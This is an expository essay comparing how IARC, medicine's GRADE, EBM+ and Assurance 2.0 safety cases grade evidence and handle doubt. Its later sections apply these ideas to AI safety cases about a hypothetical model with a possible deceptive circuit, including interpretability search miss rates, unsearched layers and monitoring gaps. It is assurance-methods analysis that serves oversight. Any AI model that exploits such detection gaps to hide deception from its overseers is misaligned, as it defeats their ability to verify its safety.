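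IARC reversed that decision in February 2011 and returned DEHP to Group 2B. By then, mice bred to have PPARα permanently active in the liver had developed enlarged livers and rapidly dividing cells but no liver tumours by 11 months of age, so activating the receptor did not seem to be enough to cause cancer. IARC also reviewed evidence that DEHP acts on other receptors, including a variant found in human liver cells that rats and mice can't produce. In one mouse study, about 6% of the changes in gene activity that DEHP caused did not require PPARα.

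Some of the newer evidence still favoured the original argument. Mice with the human version of PPARα, for example, did not develop liver tumours when researchers gave them WY-14,643. But to discount the animal tumours, IARC had to be confident both that the PPARα mechanism was weaker in humans and that no other mechanism contributed to the tumours.

This makes mechanistic downgrades harder to justify than upgrades. An upgrade can rely on one mechanism that operates in humans, but a downgrade requires experts to rule out every other mechanism that might explain the animal tumours. A downgrade therefore depends on a negative claim, like "no deceptive circuit present" in interpretability.

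### Disputes over the mechanistic rules

The chemical industry has criticised IARC's use of mechanistic data. In 2017 Richard Becker of the American Chemistry Council, the trade association for US chemical manufacturers, and colleagues tested whether data from automated chemical screening, sorted by key characteristic as IARC had done, could predict which chemicals the US Environmental Protection Agency had classified as potential cancer hazards. They reported that the predictions were no better than chance. They wanted IARC to require evidence for the specific pathway by which a chemical causes cancer.

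The association's members have a financial interest in fewer chemicals being classified as carcinogens, but it is reasonable to ask whether the key characteristics predict cancer. IARC's 2019 rules partly address this objection by allowing automated screening data only as additional or supporting evidence. They describe the large screening programmes as a way to choose chemicals for further testing. A poor result from these data doesn't show that the key characteristics would fail to predict cancer with better evidence.

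Others think IARC is too cautious. *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis* discusses vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen, and its relatives vinyl bromide and vinyl fluoride. Human enzymes convert all three into substances that can damage DNA. All three cause the same kinds of DNA damage in laboratory tests and the same rare blood-vessel tumours in rats and mice. The paper calls it "unethical" to wait for cancers in people before classifying the two relatives as human carcinogens. Under the 2019 table, similarity to vinyl chloride can by itself place them no higher than Group 2A.

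The table can also produce inconsistent results. Williamson, a philosopher who served on the 2018 advisory group, gives the example of styrene, which manufacturers use to make polystyrene. The body turns styrene into styrene-7,8-oxide, and experts at a 2018 meeting considered this by far the most plausible way that styrene could cause cancer. The human evidence was limited for styrene but inadequate for the oxide, and the animal evidence was sufficient for both. The table therefore gave styrene a preliminary group of 2A but the oxide only 2B.

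If styrene causes cancer only through the oxide, any evidence that styrene causes cancer is also evidence that the oxide does, so the oxide shouldn't be in a lower group than styrene. The final groups happened to be consistent, because mechanistic evidence raised the oxide to 2A. But the problem could recur under the 2019 table if the strong mechanistic evidence came only from animals.

Williamson traces the problem to IARC's practice of evaluating each agent almost entirely on evidence about that agent. He suggests an exception for cases where experts know how two agents are related, which he considers compatible with the 2019 preamble. Reviewers could also check related classifications for contradictions, and the same check would apply to any lookup table for evidence about AI models.

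### Evidence that an agent does not cause cancer

IARC has a fourth rating for human and animal studies, "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity". In humans, the rating requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of human exposure, consistently find no increase in cancer, and have results precise enough to leave little room for an effect. In animals, it requires well-conducted studies in both sexes of at least two species.

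Even then, the rating applies only to the conditions researchers studied, such as particular cancers, populations, exposure levels and periods of follow-up. IARC adds that nobody can exclude a very small risk. If researchers give an agent to 50 rats and find no tumours, the true tumour rate at that dose could still be almost 6%, by the same 95% upper bound as before.

Mechanistic evidence doesn't have an equivalent rating. If an agent shows none of the key characteristics in laboratory tests, the experts classify the mechanistic evidence as "inadequate", the same rating they use when there are few data or the studies are flawed. A reader who sees only that rating can't tell whether researchers tested the agent thoroughly and found nothing or barely tested it.

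IARC used to have a Group 4 for agents that were "probably not carcinogenic to humans". IARC's archived list for its first 117 volumes lists 505 agents in Group 3 and one in Group 4, caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon. According to the evaluation on IPCS INCHEM, a chemical safety website, no studies had examined cancer in people exposed to caprolactam. IARC relied on animal evidence, which it rated as showing "lack of carcinogenicity". Caprolactam had damaged chromosomes in human blood cells in the laboratory, but most other tests for genetic damage in mammals and bacteria were negative.

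The 2018 advisory group recommended merging Group 4 into Group 3. It noted that the public had misunderstood Group 4, and that IARC evaluates agents only when there is some reason to suspect them. There is almost always some evidence of a hazard, so few agents could qualify for Group 4. The advisory group also thought it nearly impossible to show from human studies that an agent is harmless, because researchers would need to cover every susceptible population, type of exposure and type of cancer.

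These are good reasons for making it hard to get into Group 4, but abolishing the group also removed information, because Group 3 now mixes agents that hardly anyone has studied with agents that have passed extensive tests. In *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately*, Smith and Perfetti (2019) examined a random sample of Group 3 chemicals and concluded that about a quarter belonged in Group 4. If that were true of all 499 agents then in Group 3, about 125 would have qualified.

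As a partial substitute, IARC lets a Working Group add a sentence to a Group 3 evaluation describing the agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. This requires evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity in both people and animals, or in animals alone if there is also strong negative mechanistic evidence. Caprolactam might not have met this standard, given the results in human blood cells.

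Without such a sentence, Group 3 often means that nobody knows whether the agent causes cancer. IARC warns that Group 3 is not a finding of safety, but people have read it as one. Two months after the meeting on DEHP, a trade magazine ran the headline *DEHP cleared of cancer charge* (2000) and reported that, according to IARC, the chemical "does not cause cancer". The web page for IARC's *Some Industrial Chemicals* (2000), which contains the evaluation, now carries a warning that some companies have made the same false claim.

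### Strength of evidence and size of risk

IARC's groups reflect how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. The main objection to the groups is that people mistake them for a ranking of danger. Tobacco smoking and gasoline are both in Group 1, but that doesn't mean they are equally dangerous.

Imagine two solvents. Large, careful studies prove that the first raises a worker's lifetime chance of a certain cancer from 1% to 1.01%. Smaller studies suggest that the second triples it to 3%, but they can't rule out confounding. With no other evidence, the agency would put the first in Group 1 and the second in Group 2B. A factory manager who took the groups as a ranking of danger might replace the first solvent with the second. If the smaller studies were right, the switch would raise a worker's chance of this cancer from 1.01% to 3%.

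IARC replies that identifying hazards is separate from measuring risk and has to come first. Risk depends on exposure, which varies between places and is often unknown, so IARC identifies hazards even when the risk looks low in some settings. A small risk can still cause many cancers if enough people face it. IARC leaves governments and other agencies to estimate the risk and decide what to do. In 2019 it changed the title of the Monographs from "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

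This is why IARC doesn't rank agents by risk, but its wording can still confuse readers. IARC says that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance, although both words usually describe how likely something is. The advisory group considered alternatives such as "presumed human carcinogen", a term from an international system for labelling chemicals. It rejected them because other agencies used those terms with different criteria, and because new terms could be hard to translate. It also decided against merging Groups 2A and 2B, because that would have hidden a difference in the strength of evidence and made past evaluations harder to interpret.

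## How does medicine's GRADE system rate certainty up and down?

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates how confident reviewers can be that an effect exists, that it is large enough to matter, or that it is too small to matter. It considers size because doctors and patients usually need to know whether a drug's benefit is large enough to justify its side effects. IARC, by contrast, can put a chemical in Group 1 without estimating how many cancers it causes. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) is the first of seven papers on a simplified version of GRADE.

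### Levels and targets

GRADE has four levels of certainty, each with its own wording. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at "high". Evidence from observational studies starts at "low", because patients who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that researchers can't fully correct for. Reviewers then lower or raise the level for stated reasons.

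| Certainty | Wording when the finding is a benefit |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

GRADE uses "likely" to express moderate certainty, without assigning it a probability, whereas IPCC climate reports use it for a probability of at least 66%.

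Before rating the evidence, reviewers choose what to rate their certainty in, which GRADE calls the target. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two thresholds for this. One is zero, for reviewers who want to know whether a treatment has any effect. The other is the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. If the best estimate of the effect exceeds that difference, reviewers rate their certainty that the true effect is important, and if it falls short, they rate their certainty that the true effect is unimportant.

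The choice of threshold can change the grade even when the trials are the same. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. The whole interval is above zero, so reviewers wouldn't lower their certainty that the drugs prevent some deaths. If they set the minimal important difference at 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval would include unimportant effects, and they would rate the evidence down. If they set it at 5, they wouldn't. Barrett and colleagues described the same trade-off for AI safety cases.

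### From high to low in one example

Vasculitis is inflammation of the blood vessels that doctors treat with corticosteroids. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues discuss a review that compared a reduced dose with the standard one. The reduced dose led to an estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more.

The evidence starts at high certainty. Suppose the reviewers set the minimal important difference at 10 deaths per 1,000. The estimated reduction of 21 exceeds this, so they rate their certainty that there is an important reduction in deaths. But the interval includes reductions smaller than 10, so they rate the evidence down to moderate for imprecision. The interval also includes increases larger than 10, so the reduced dose could do important harm, which justifies rating the evidence down again, to low.

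If the reviewers have no other concerns, they would report that the reduced dose "may" result in an important reduction in deaths. GRADE suggests that reviewers who are unsure whether to lower the rating by one level or two ask whether "likely" or "may" would give readers the right impression. This check is sensible, but the reviewers' overall impression can then determine the grade that is supposed to inform that impression.

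### Reasons to rate down

Imprecision is one of five reasons for lowering a grade.

| Reason | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Weaknesses in how researchers designed or ran the studies |
| Imprecision | A confidence interval that crosses the chosen threshold |
| Inconsistency | Differences between study results that nobody can explain |
| Indirectness | A mismatch between the studies and the question |
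| Publication bias | Signs that studies with unwelcome results are missing |

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers risk of bias. Reviewers first classify each study as having a low or high risk of bias. A study might be high-risk because patients knew which treatment they were getting, for example. If high-risk studies carry most of the weight in the combined estimate (the paper suggests a cut-off of 55% or 65%), reviewers usually lower the certainty rating. Otherwise, they check whether low-risk and high-risk studies give different results. In one review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by one day in low-risk trials and by more than four days in high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and didn't lower the rating. If the results had been similar, they could have used all the trials, again without lowering the rating.

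Nobody knows how many weaknesses should make a study "high risk". Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite three reviews that set the threshold at one, two and three high-risk items. They consider one or two reasonable and more than two questionable. They also doubt that anyone will ever find out how often a risk of bias produces actual bias.

Sometimes a bias strengthens a conclusion. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew which patients were taking it, so they would have been quicker to blame the drug for patients' symptoms. Yet the trials recorded somewhat fewer adverse events with primaquine than without it. Since the bias would have raised the number recorded with primaquine, the reviewers didn't lower their certainty that the drug causes no important increase in adverse events. Cochrane's *When to rate down certainty of evidence* (2026), a training session from an organisation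 that produces systematic reviews, gives the general rule that reviewers should lower a grade only if a concern creates reasonable doubt about whether the true effect is within the target.

Publication bias is harder to judge because the evidence for it is missing. Antidepressants are an exception because the US Food and Drug Administration had a register of 74 trials. It considered 38 of them positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive. Someone who read only the journals would have found that 48 of 51 trials were positive, or 94%, when the true figure across all 74 was 51%. Without a register, reviewers look for indirect signs, such as a set of small trials all funded by industry.

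Reviewers should also be cautious about very large effects, because later trials often fail to reproduce them. If a treatment appears to reduce a risk by more than about 30 or 40%, reviewers using GRADE check whether the trials together have as many patients as a single well-planned trial would need to detect a more modest reduction. If they don't, reviewers should consider lowering the grade even when the confidence interval is far from the threshold.

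Reviewers can only move a grade in whole steps, so a grade doesn't show how close it was to the next one. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency* (2026) describes antimalarial trials that had too few patients to detect a 25% reduction in risk but enough to detect a 30% reduction. It treats this as a concern at the lower end of "serious" and recommends reporting where in its category a grade falls. Readers could then distinguish a "moderate" that was almost "high" from one that was almost "low".

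### How "little or no effect" can earn high certainty

IARC dropped its group for agents that are probably not carcinogenic, partly because so few could qualify. In GRADE, a negative finding can receive the highest grade if reviewers first define a range of effects too small to matter, from the minimal important harm to the minimal important benefit.

Reviewers may plan to rate their certainty that a treatment has some effect, then find that the estimate is close to zero. In that case, *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null*, by Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues, recommends that they rate their certainty in "little or no effect" instead. Rating their certainty in a benefit would mislead readers, because the data suggest that there is hardly any. It would also penalise precise evidence, since even a very narrow interval around zero includes both benefit and harm. With the new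 target, reviewers should lower the grade for imprecision unless the entire interval lies within the range that counts as little or no effect.

One GRADE example concerns corticosteroids for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Seventeen trials with 4,243 patients found an estimated 3 more gastrointestinal bleeds per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 5 fewer to 13 more. If reviewers decide that even 13 extra bleeds per 1,000 would be unimportant, and they have no other concerns, they can leave the grade at high and report that corticosteroids have little or no effect on bleeding.

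A different review compared a lower blood pressure target with the standard one in patients with cardiovascular disease. The estimated difference in deaths was zero, but the interval ran from 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 10 more. If a difference of 5 deaths per 1,000 matters, this evidence is compatible with both an important benefit and an important harm. Zeng and colleagues would lower the grade by at least one level and perhaps two.

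Precision matters more for claims of this kind because the confidence interval has to fit between two limits. A claim of benefit has only one limit to clear, and a large effect can clear it even with a wide interval. When the true effect is zero, the interval fits only if it is narrow enough, which takes a lot of data. The width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of patients. The blood pressure trials had 9,595 patients and an interval of plus or minus 10 per 1,000. Halving that to plus or minus 5 would take about four times as many patients, or 38,000, and reducing it to plus or minus 1 would take about 960,000.

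Reviewers using GRADE cannot reach high certainty that a treatment has exactly zero effect, because every confidence interval has some width. They can prove the claim only after saying how small an effect they are willing to ignore, which a claim like "no deceptive circuit present" does not specify.

That choice can also be abused. A drug company that wanted to report "little or no effect" on deaths could decide, after seeing the blood pressure results, that a difference of 15 deaths per 1,000 is unimportant. The interval would fit within that range, and the grade would stay high. Zeng and colleagues recommend that reviewers state in their protocol that they may switch targets, but let them choose whether to specify the range in advance. Requiring them to specify it would be better for safety claims, because the people making those claims often benefit from a wide range.

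### Reasons to rate up, and when they don't apply

Observational evidence starts at low certainty but can rise to moderate or even high. Under Core GRADE, reviewers can raise the rating for two reasons: a large effect, or a dose-response gradient, meaning that more of the treatment produces more of the effect.

Guyatt, Wang and colleagues judge whether an effect is large by its relative risk, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the grade one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it two. They chose these thresholds because modelling studies found that hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to produce effects of that size.

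A calculation shows why. Suppose a treatment does nothing, but some patients have an unrecorded habit that triples their risk. If 80% of treated patients and only 20% of the others have the habit, the treated group's risk will be about 1.9 times as high, still below 2 despite the severe imbalance. Even if every treated patient had the habit and nobody else did, the relative risk would be 3. A relative risk above 5 would require a habit that multiplies risk by more than 5, and researchers would probably have noticed a factor that powerful.

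For example, observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, with an interval from 2.98 to 6.68. The whole interval is above 2, so the evidence moves up one level, from low to moderate. It doesn't move up two levels because the estimate is below 5.

Reviewers can't raise a grade for a large effect if they have already lowered it for risk of bias, since the bias might have made the effect look large. They also can't raise it if the confidence interval includes effects smaller than the threshold for a large effect. A dose-response gradient doesn't raise the grade if reviewers suspect that something else rises with the dose. For example, several studies found that people who drank more coffee had higher rates of pancreatic cancer, but the cause turned out to be smoking, because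 heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

GRADE also makes an exception to its low starting point for harms that rarely occur without the treatment. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 were admitted to hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. The study had no comparison group, which would normally mean very low certainty. But the bowel seldom perforates by itself in any given month, so the researchers could safely assume that the rate without a colonoscopy was close to zero. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues consider such evidence to be of high certainty.

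### Do the levels predict anything?

If the levels mean what readers think, high-certainty findings should hold up better than low-certainty ones when new studies appear. In *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*, Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015) asked 244 people who write or use systematic reviews how likely a result at each level was to stay substantially the same. Their minimum estimates averaged 86% for high certainty, 61% for moderate and 34% for low. Writers and users gave similar answers, so they at least understood the terms in the same way.

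To test whether these expectations were right, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, took 50 medical findings that Cochrane reviewers had eventually graded "high" and reconstructed the evidence for each at earlier points, such as after the first four or six trials. This gave 160 partial sets of evidence. Thirteen professional reviewers graded them without knowing the final results, using a US variant of GRADE that calls the lowest level "insufficient". The researchers counted an early estimate as stable if it had a similar size and the same statistical significance as the final estimate.

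Under the strictest of three definitions of "similar", 71% of the estimates graded high were stable, compared with the 86% expected. Among those graded insufficient, 54% were stable, when people expected at most 33%. Only the moderate grade matched expectations. The researchers also measured how often a randomly chosen stable estimate had a better grade than a randomly chosen unstable one, counting ties as half. A perfect system would score 100%, and grades assigned at random would score 50% on average. GRADE scored between 56 and 58%, depending on the definition of "similar".

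Those results are poor, but the reviewers graded only 17 of the 160 sets as high, so 71% means 12 out of 17. If the true rate were 86%, 12 or fewer would still occur about 8% of the time. The sample also included only findings that eventually reached high certainty. Early trials on those topics may have been unusually reliable, which would make the lower grades look too strict. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* concludes that many low and insufficient grades were too strict, but this might not hold for topics where the evidence never improved.

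A newer study, *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), avoids that problem by comparing 150 Cochrane reviews, whatever their original grade, with later versions that included more data.

| Original certainty | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

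High-certainty findings stayed unchanged more often here than people expected (27 of 29). Below that level, the grades showed no clear order, and very low certainty findings stayed unchanged about as often as moderate ones. The number of limitations reviewers identified predicted whether a finding would change somewhat better than the grades did. The share of unchanged findings fell from 93% with no limitations to 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three.

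Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, in *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects*, are more optimistic about the lower levels. They also compared 150 pairs of Cochrane reviews, but checked whether the estimated effect size changed by more than 10%. The share of estimates that stayed within that margin fell by about 20 percentage points with each step down the scale. With a 5% margin, the pattern was less clear, but the top grade still stood out, with about 53% of high-certainty estimates staying within it, compared with 25% of the rest. The difference between "high" and everything else therefore has better support than the differences among the lower three levels.

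All of these studies measure whether estimates are stable, which is easier to check than whether they are true. An updated review still contains the old trials, so if those trials were large, its estimate can't move far. And if new trials share a flaw with the old ones, the estimate can stay stable and still be wrong. Such a flaw should be less likely in highly graded evidence, but these studies couldn't detect it.

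Reviewers also disagree about which grade to give, even when they follow the same published rules. In Gartlehner and colleagues' test, two people graded each set of evidence independently, and their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Roughly, just over half of the variation in grades came from differences in the evidence, and the rest from the reviewers. The reviewers' experience varied widely, and almost half had used GRADE for five reviews or fewer. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) were more favourable, concluding that GRADE is reproducible. According to Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013), reviewers agree less when the evidence is more complex.

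### Mechanistic evidence and indirectness

IARC rates mechanistic evidence separately, but GRADE does not. GRADE accounts for it mostly under indirectness, which *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines as a mismatch between the question and the best available evidence. The mismatch can involve the patients, the treatment, the alternative it was compared with, or the outcome measured.

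Reviewers can check whether a drug works equally well in younger and older patients if the trials include both. If the trials include only younger patients, reviewers have to reason from basic research or similar conditions about whether the effect would differ in older ones. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues call such mechanistic reasoning "less secure" than direct evidence. They advise reviewers to lower the grade if a substantial difference is likely, but usually not if the patients differ only in something like age or ethnic background, because such factors seldom change how well a treatment works.

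Mechanistic evidence can still be decisive. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. These antibodies work by binding to the virus's spike protein. The omicron variant had an altered spike, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less effectively. Nobody had run trials in patients with omicron. The WHO panel concluded that the original trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the antibodies.

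Reviewers also depend on knowledge of mechanisms when researchers measure a surrogate, a stand-in for the outcome patients care about. For example, kidney disease can disturb the balance of calcium and phosphate, which can lead to broken bones. A drug that corrects the balance might not prevent fractures, so reviewers would lower the grade by two levels. Improved bone density is stronger evidence that a drug prevents fractures, so they might lower the grade by only one level.

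Several concerns together can lower the certainty of randomised trial evidence from high to very low. One review compared catheter and open surgical procedures for a narrowed heart valve. Patients care about whether their symptoms return years later, but the trials measured the area of the valve after 30 months. The reviewers lowered the grade to very low because of this indirect outcome, imprecision and inconsistency.

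Indirect evidence can also give more certainty than direct evidence. Patients on dialysis who need a new heart valve can choose a mechanical one, which requires long-term blood thinners, or one made from animal tissue, which doesn't. Observational studies of these patients gave only very low certainty about which valve causes more bleeding. The reviewers instead used five randomised trials in other patients, where the blood thinner warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding compared with a placebo. After lowering the grade one level for indirectness, they had moderate certainty that mechanical valves cause more bleeding.

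In all these cases, a mechanism affects how far reviewers lower a grade. Core GRADE doesn't list mechanistic evidence among the reasons for raising one. A well-understood mechanism can therefore prevent a further downgrade of observational evidence but, unlike in IARC's table, can't raise it above low certainty.

### The EBM+ alternative

EBM+, a group of researchers who want evidence-based medicine to make more use of mechanisms, objects to this approach. One of its members is Williamson, the philosopher who pointed out the problem with IARC's classification of styrene. The group argues that a correlation between a treatment and an outcome isn't enough to establish causation, since bias or confounding could explain the correlation. Establishing causation normally also requires good reason to think that a mechanism connects the two and could account for the size of the correlation.

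Parkkinen and colleagues set out a procedure for this in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (2018). Reviewers rate two claims separately, one about the correlation and one about the mechanism. Each claim gets a place on a seven-step scale:

1. Established
2. Provisionally established
3. Arguable
4. Speculative
5. Arguably false
6. Provisionally ruled out
7. Ruled out

GRADE would express strong evidence against a mechanism as high certainty in a negative claim. The rating includes the direction of the evidence, so readers can tell whether a mechanism is doubtful because nobody has studied it or because studies have contradicted it. IARC's "inadequate" rating for mechanistic evidence does not make that distinction.

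Reviewers combine the two ratings by taking the lower one. If the correlation is established but the mechanism is only arguable, the causal claim is arguable. If the mechanism is ruled out, the causal claim is ruled out too, however strong the correlation.

The rule of taking the lower rating makes sense if causation requires both the correlation and the mechanism, because a conclusion can't be more probable than either claim it depends on. It can be less probable, though. If reviewers are 80% sure of each claim and their doubts about the two are unrelated, the chance that both are true is only 64%. The lower rating is therefore the highest grade the causal claim could deserve, and reviewers might have reason to go below it.

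Doctors have used many effective treatments without knowing how they worked. The EBM+ procedure allows for this, because reviewers need to establish only that some mechanism exists, not how it works. Large, careful trials can support that claim by ruling out other explanations for a correlation. Laboratory studies that confirm a specific mechanism can also make a correlation more credible. The same study can therefore count towards the ratings for both correlation and mechanism, so reviewers have to avoid treating the two as independent.

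The extra rating will seldom change the conclusion for a treatment with excellent trials, but it matters more when trials are weak or involve the wrong patients. With the covid-19 antibodies, for example, reviewers using GRADE record the laboratory findings as a reason for calling the trials indirect. Under EBM+, they would separately rate the claim that the antibodies can still neutralise the virus. If readers later learned that the laboratory tests were faulty, they would know which rating to change.

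## How do safety cases state confidence and handle doubts?

GRADE and the EBM+ procedure each grade one finding at a time. A safety case can contain hundreds of claims that depend on one another, so its authors also need to know how doubt about a claim near the bottom affects the claim at the top. Assurance 2.0, the demanding style of safety case that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby devised, has one of the most developed methods for working this out.

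Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. They want reviewers to ask whether the argument is sound, what reasons for doubt anyone has found, and whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. The goal is a case so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision to deploy the system.

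### Soundness before probability

In Assurance 2.0, an argument is sound if the claims at each step guarantee the claim above them and the evidence at the bottom is strong enough to accept. Reviewers judge each argument as either sound or not sound.

Suppose the developer of M argues that M has no deceptive circuit because neither the first forty layers nor the last forty contain one. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a circuit could have parts in both halves. The developer could repair the argument by adding the side-claim "no deceptive circuit spans both halves", and reviewers would then know to ask for evidence of it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer an argument whose conclusion follows to one that merely suggests its conclusion, because the second kind leaves a doubt unstated.

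Bloomfield and Rushby separate what someone measured from what the measurement means, and illustrate the difference with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines had fewer holes because planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not returned, so he recommended adding armour where returning planes had fewer holes. Similarly, "the search found no deceptive circuit" describes a measurement, and concluding that "M has no deceptive circuit" requires an argument about what the search could have missed.

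Bloomfield and Rushby assign probabilities only after reviewers have judged a case sound. A developer might be 99% sure about each half of M's layers, but those probabilities wouldn't cover circuits that span both halves.

### How far evidence favours a claim

A claim can be very probable even if the evidence for it is worthless, because it may have been very probable to begin with. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore judge evidence by how much difference it makes, using what philosophers call confirmation measures. One, from John Maynard Keynes in 1921, compares the probability of a claim C after seeing the evidence E with its probability before:

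Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Another comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Both measures are zero when the evidence makes no difference and negative when it counts against the claim.

The search that caught all 30 planted circuits has an upper bound of 9.5% on its miss rate. If M has no deceptive circuit and the search never raises false alarms, it is certain to find nothing. If M does have one, the search finds nothing at most 9.5% of the time. An empty search is therefore at least 10.5 times as probable if M has no deceptive circuit, which gives a Good score of about 1.02 using logarithms to base 10. This score is the same for every reader, so a developer can report one figure to everyone.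 Keynes's measure, by contrast, depends on the reader's prior. An empty search multiplies the probability that M is clean by 1.1 for someone who began with a 10% probability of a deceptive circuit, and by 1.8 for someone who began at 50%.

It also forces reviewers to consider whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false. Good gave an example in which evidence that fits a claim counts against it. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no other ravens, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven, and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is a black raven. This fits the claim that all ravens are black, but it is about ten times as likely in the second world, where the claim is false.

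The measures can also show when a second piece of evidence is worth collecting. For two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the boost E₂ gives to the claim. It is largest when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but expected if the claim were true. If M has behaved well in a thousand test conversations, good behavior in a thousand more of the same kind adds little, because we already expect it. An interpretability search gives a larger boost if it could plausibly have found something the conversations missed.

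Bloomfield and Rushby expect most reviewers to apply the ideas in words, and to use numbers mainly to explore how their judgements fit together. They don't specify a score at which evidence becomes strong enough, and they advise against treating any score as a rigid criterion.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

Developers and reviewers also search for defeaters and must resolve every one they find. They can refute a defeater with a counterargument, or fix the problem by changing the system or the safety case. If neither is possible, they can explicitly accept it as a residual doubt, provided the risk is small enough. An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it applies to, and every claim that depends on that one, unsupported.

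Suppose a reviewer objects that the search of M covered only a third of its layers. The developer could refute this with records showing that the search covered them all. If the reviewer is right, the developer could search the remaining layers or narrow the claim. It could accept the gap as a residual doubt only after explaining why a circuit in the unsearched layers would pose little risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can tolerate two faults. Engineers may have good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission, but they can't rule out a third. They estimate the risk by considering how likely a third fault is and how much harm it would do. Bloomfield and Rushby sort such doubts into three levels:

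- Significant: the doubt is too serious to accept, so the developer must remove it or reduce it.
- Minor: the doubt is acceptable alone, but several together might not be, so someone has to keep track of the total.
- Negligible: even many doubts of this kind would be acceptable together.

Minor doubts can add up quickly. If a self-driving car could misread a scene for a hundred different reasons, it might do so fairly often, even if each reason is very rare.

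For AI systems, the risk from a residual doubt can be very hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues discuss a safety case that relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack, because developers can't test for attacks nobody has thought of. If monitoring might be too slow, the developer has to estimate the harm from those unknown attacks before accepting that doubt. A developer worried about unfamiliar kinds of deceptive circuit would have the same difficulty.

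At the end, the evaluators write a "sentencing statement" that gives their judgement and the reasons for it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that it cover whether the evaluators understand the system, which doubts they explored, how they dealt with bias, and what evidence could prove them wrong. Someone who later disagrees with the decision can see what the evaluators knew and considered.

### Carrying confidence up the argument

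Suppose a claim C follows from a side-claim W and subclaims S₁ to Sₙ taken together. C is true whenever all of them are, so:

P(C) ≥ P(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ)

Assurance 2.0 uses the right-hand side as the confidence in C. If the claims are independent, the developer can calculate it by multiplying their probabilities. This is the product rule:

confidence in C = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

The other method works with doubts, where the doubt about a claim is one minus its probability. The probability that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts. This gives a lower bound, known as the sum of doubts:

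confidence in C ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(W)) + (1 − P(S₁)) + … + (1 − P(Sₙ))]

For two claims at 90% each, the product rule gives 81% and the sum of doubts gives 80%. The difference is the 1% chance that both claims are false, which the sum counts twice. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts doesn't need it, because counting an overlap twice can only overstate the doubt.

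Bloomfield and Rushby expect any reasonable estimate to fall between the two results, but the combined probability can be higher than both. If two claims each have a 90% chance of being true and can only fail together, for example because one team is responsible for both, the chance that both are true is also 90%. The product rule is therefore too pessimistic when claims share causes of failure. The combined probability still can't exceed that of the weakest claim, and EBM+ reviewers use that figure when they take the lower of two ratings.

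Both methods give low confidence for large arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that rests on four others. With 99% confidence in each of the four, confidence in the claim is about 96%. If the argument branches this way for four levels, there are 256 claims at the bottom. With 99% confidence in each of those, the product rule gives less than 8% confidence in the top claim, and the sum of doubts gives zero.

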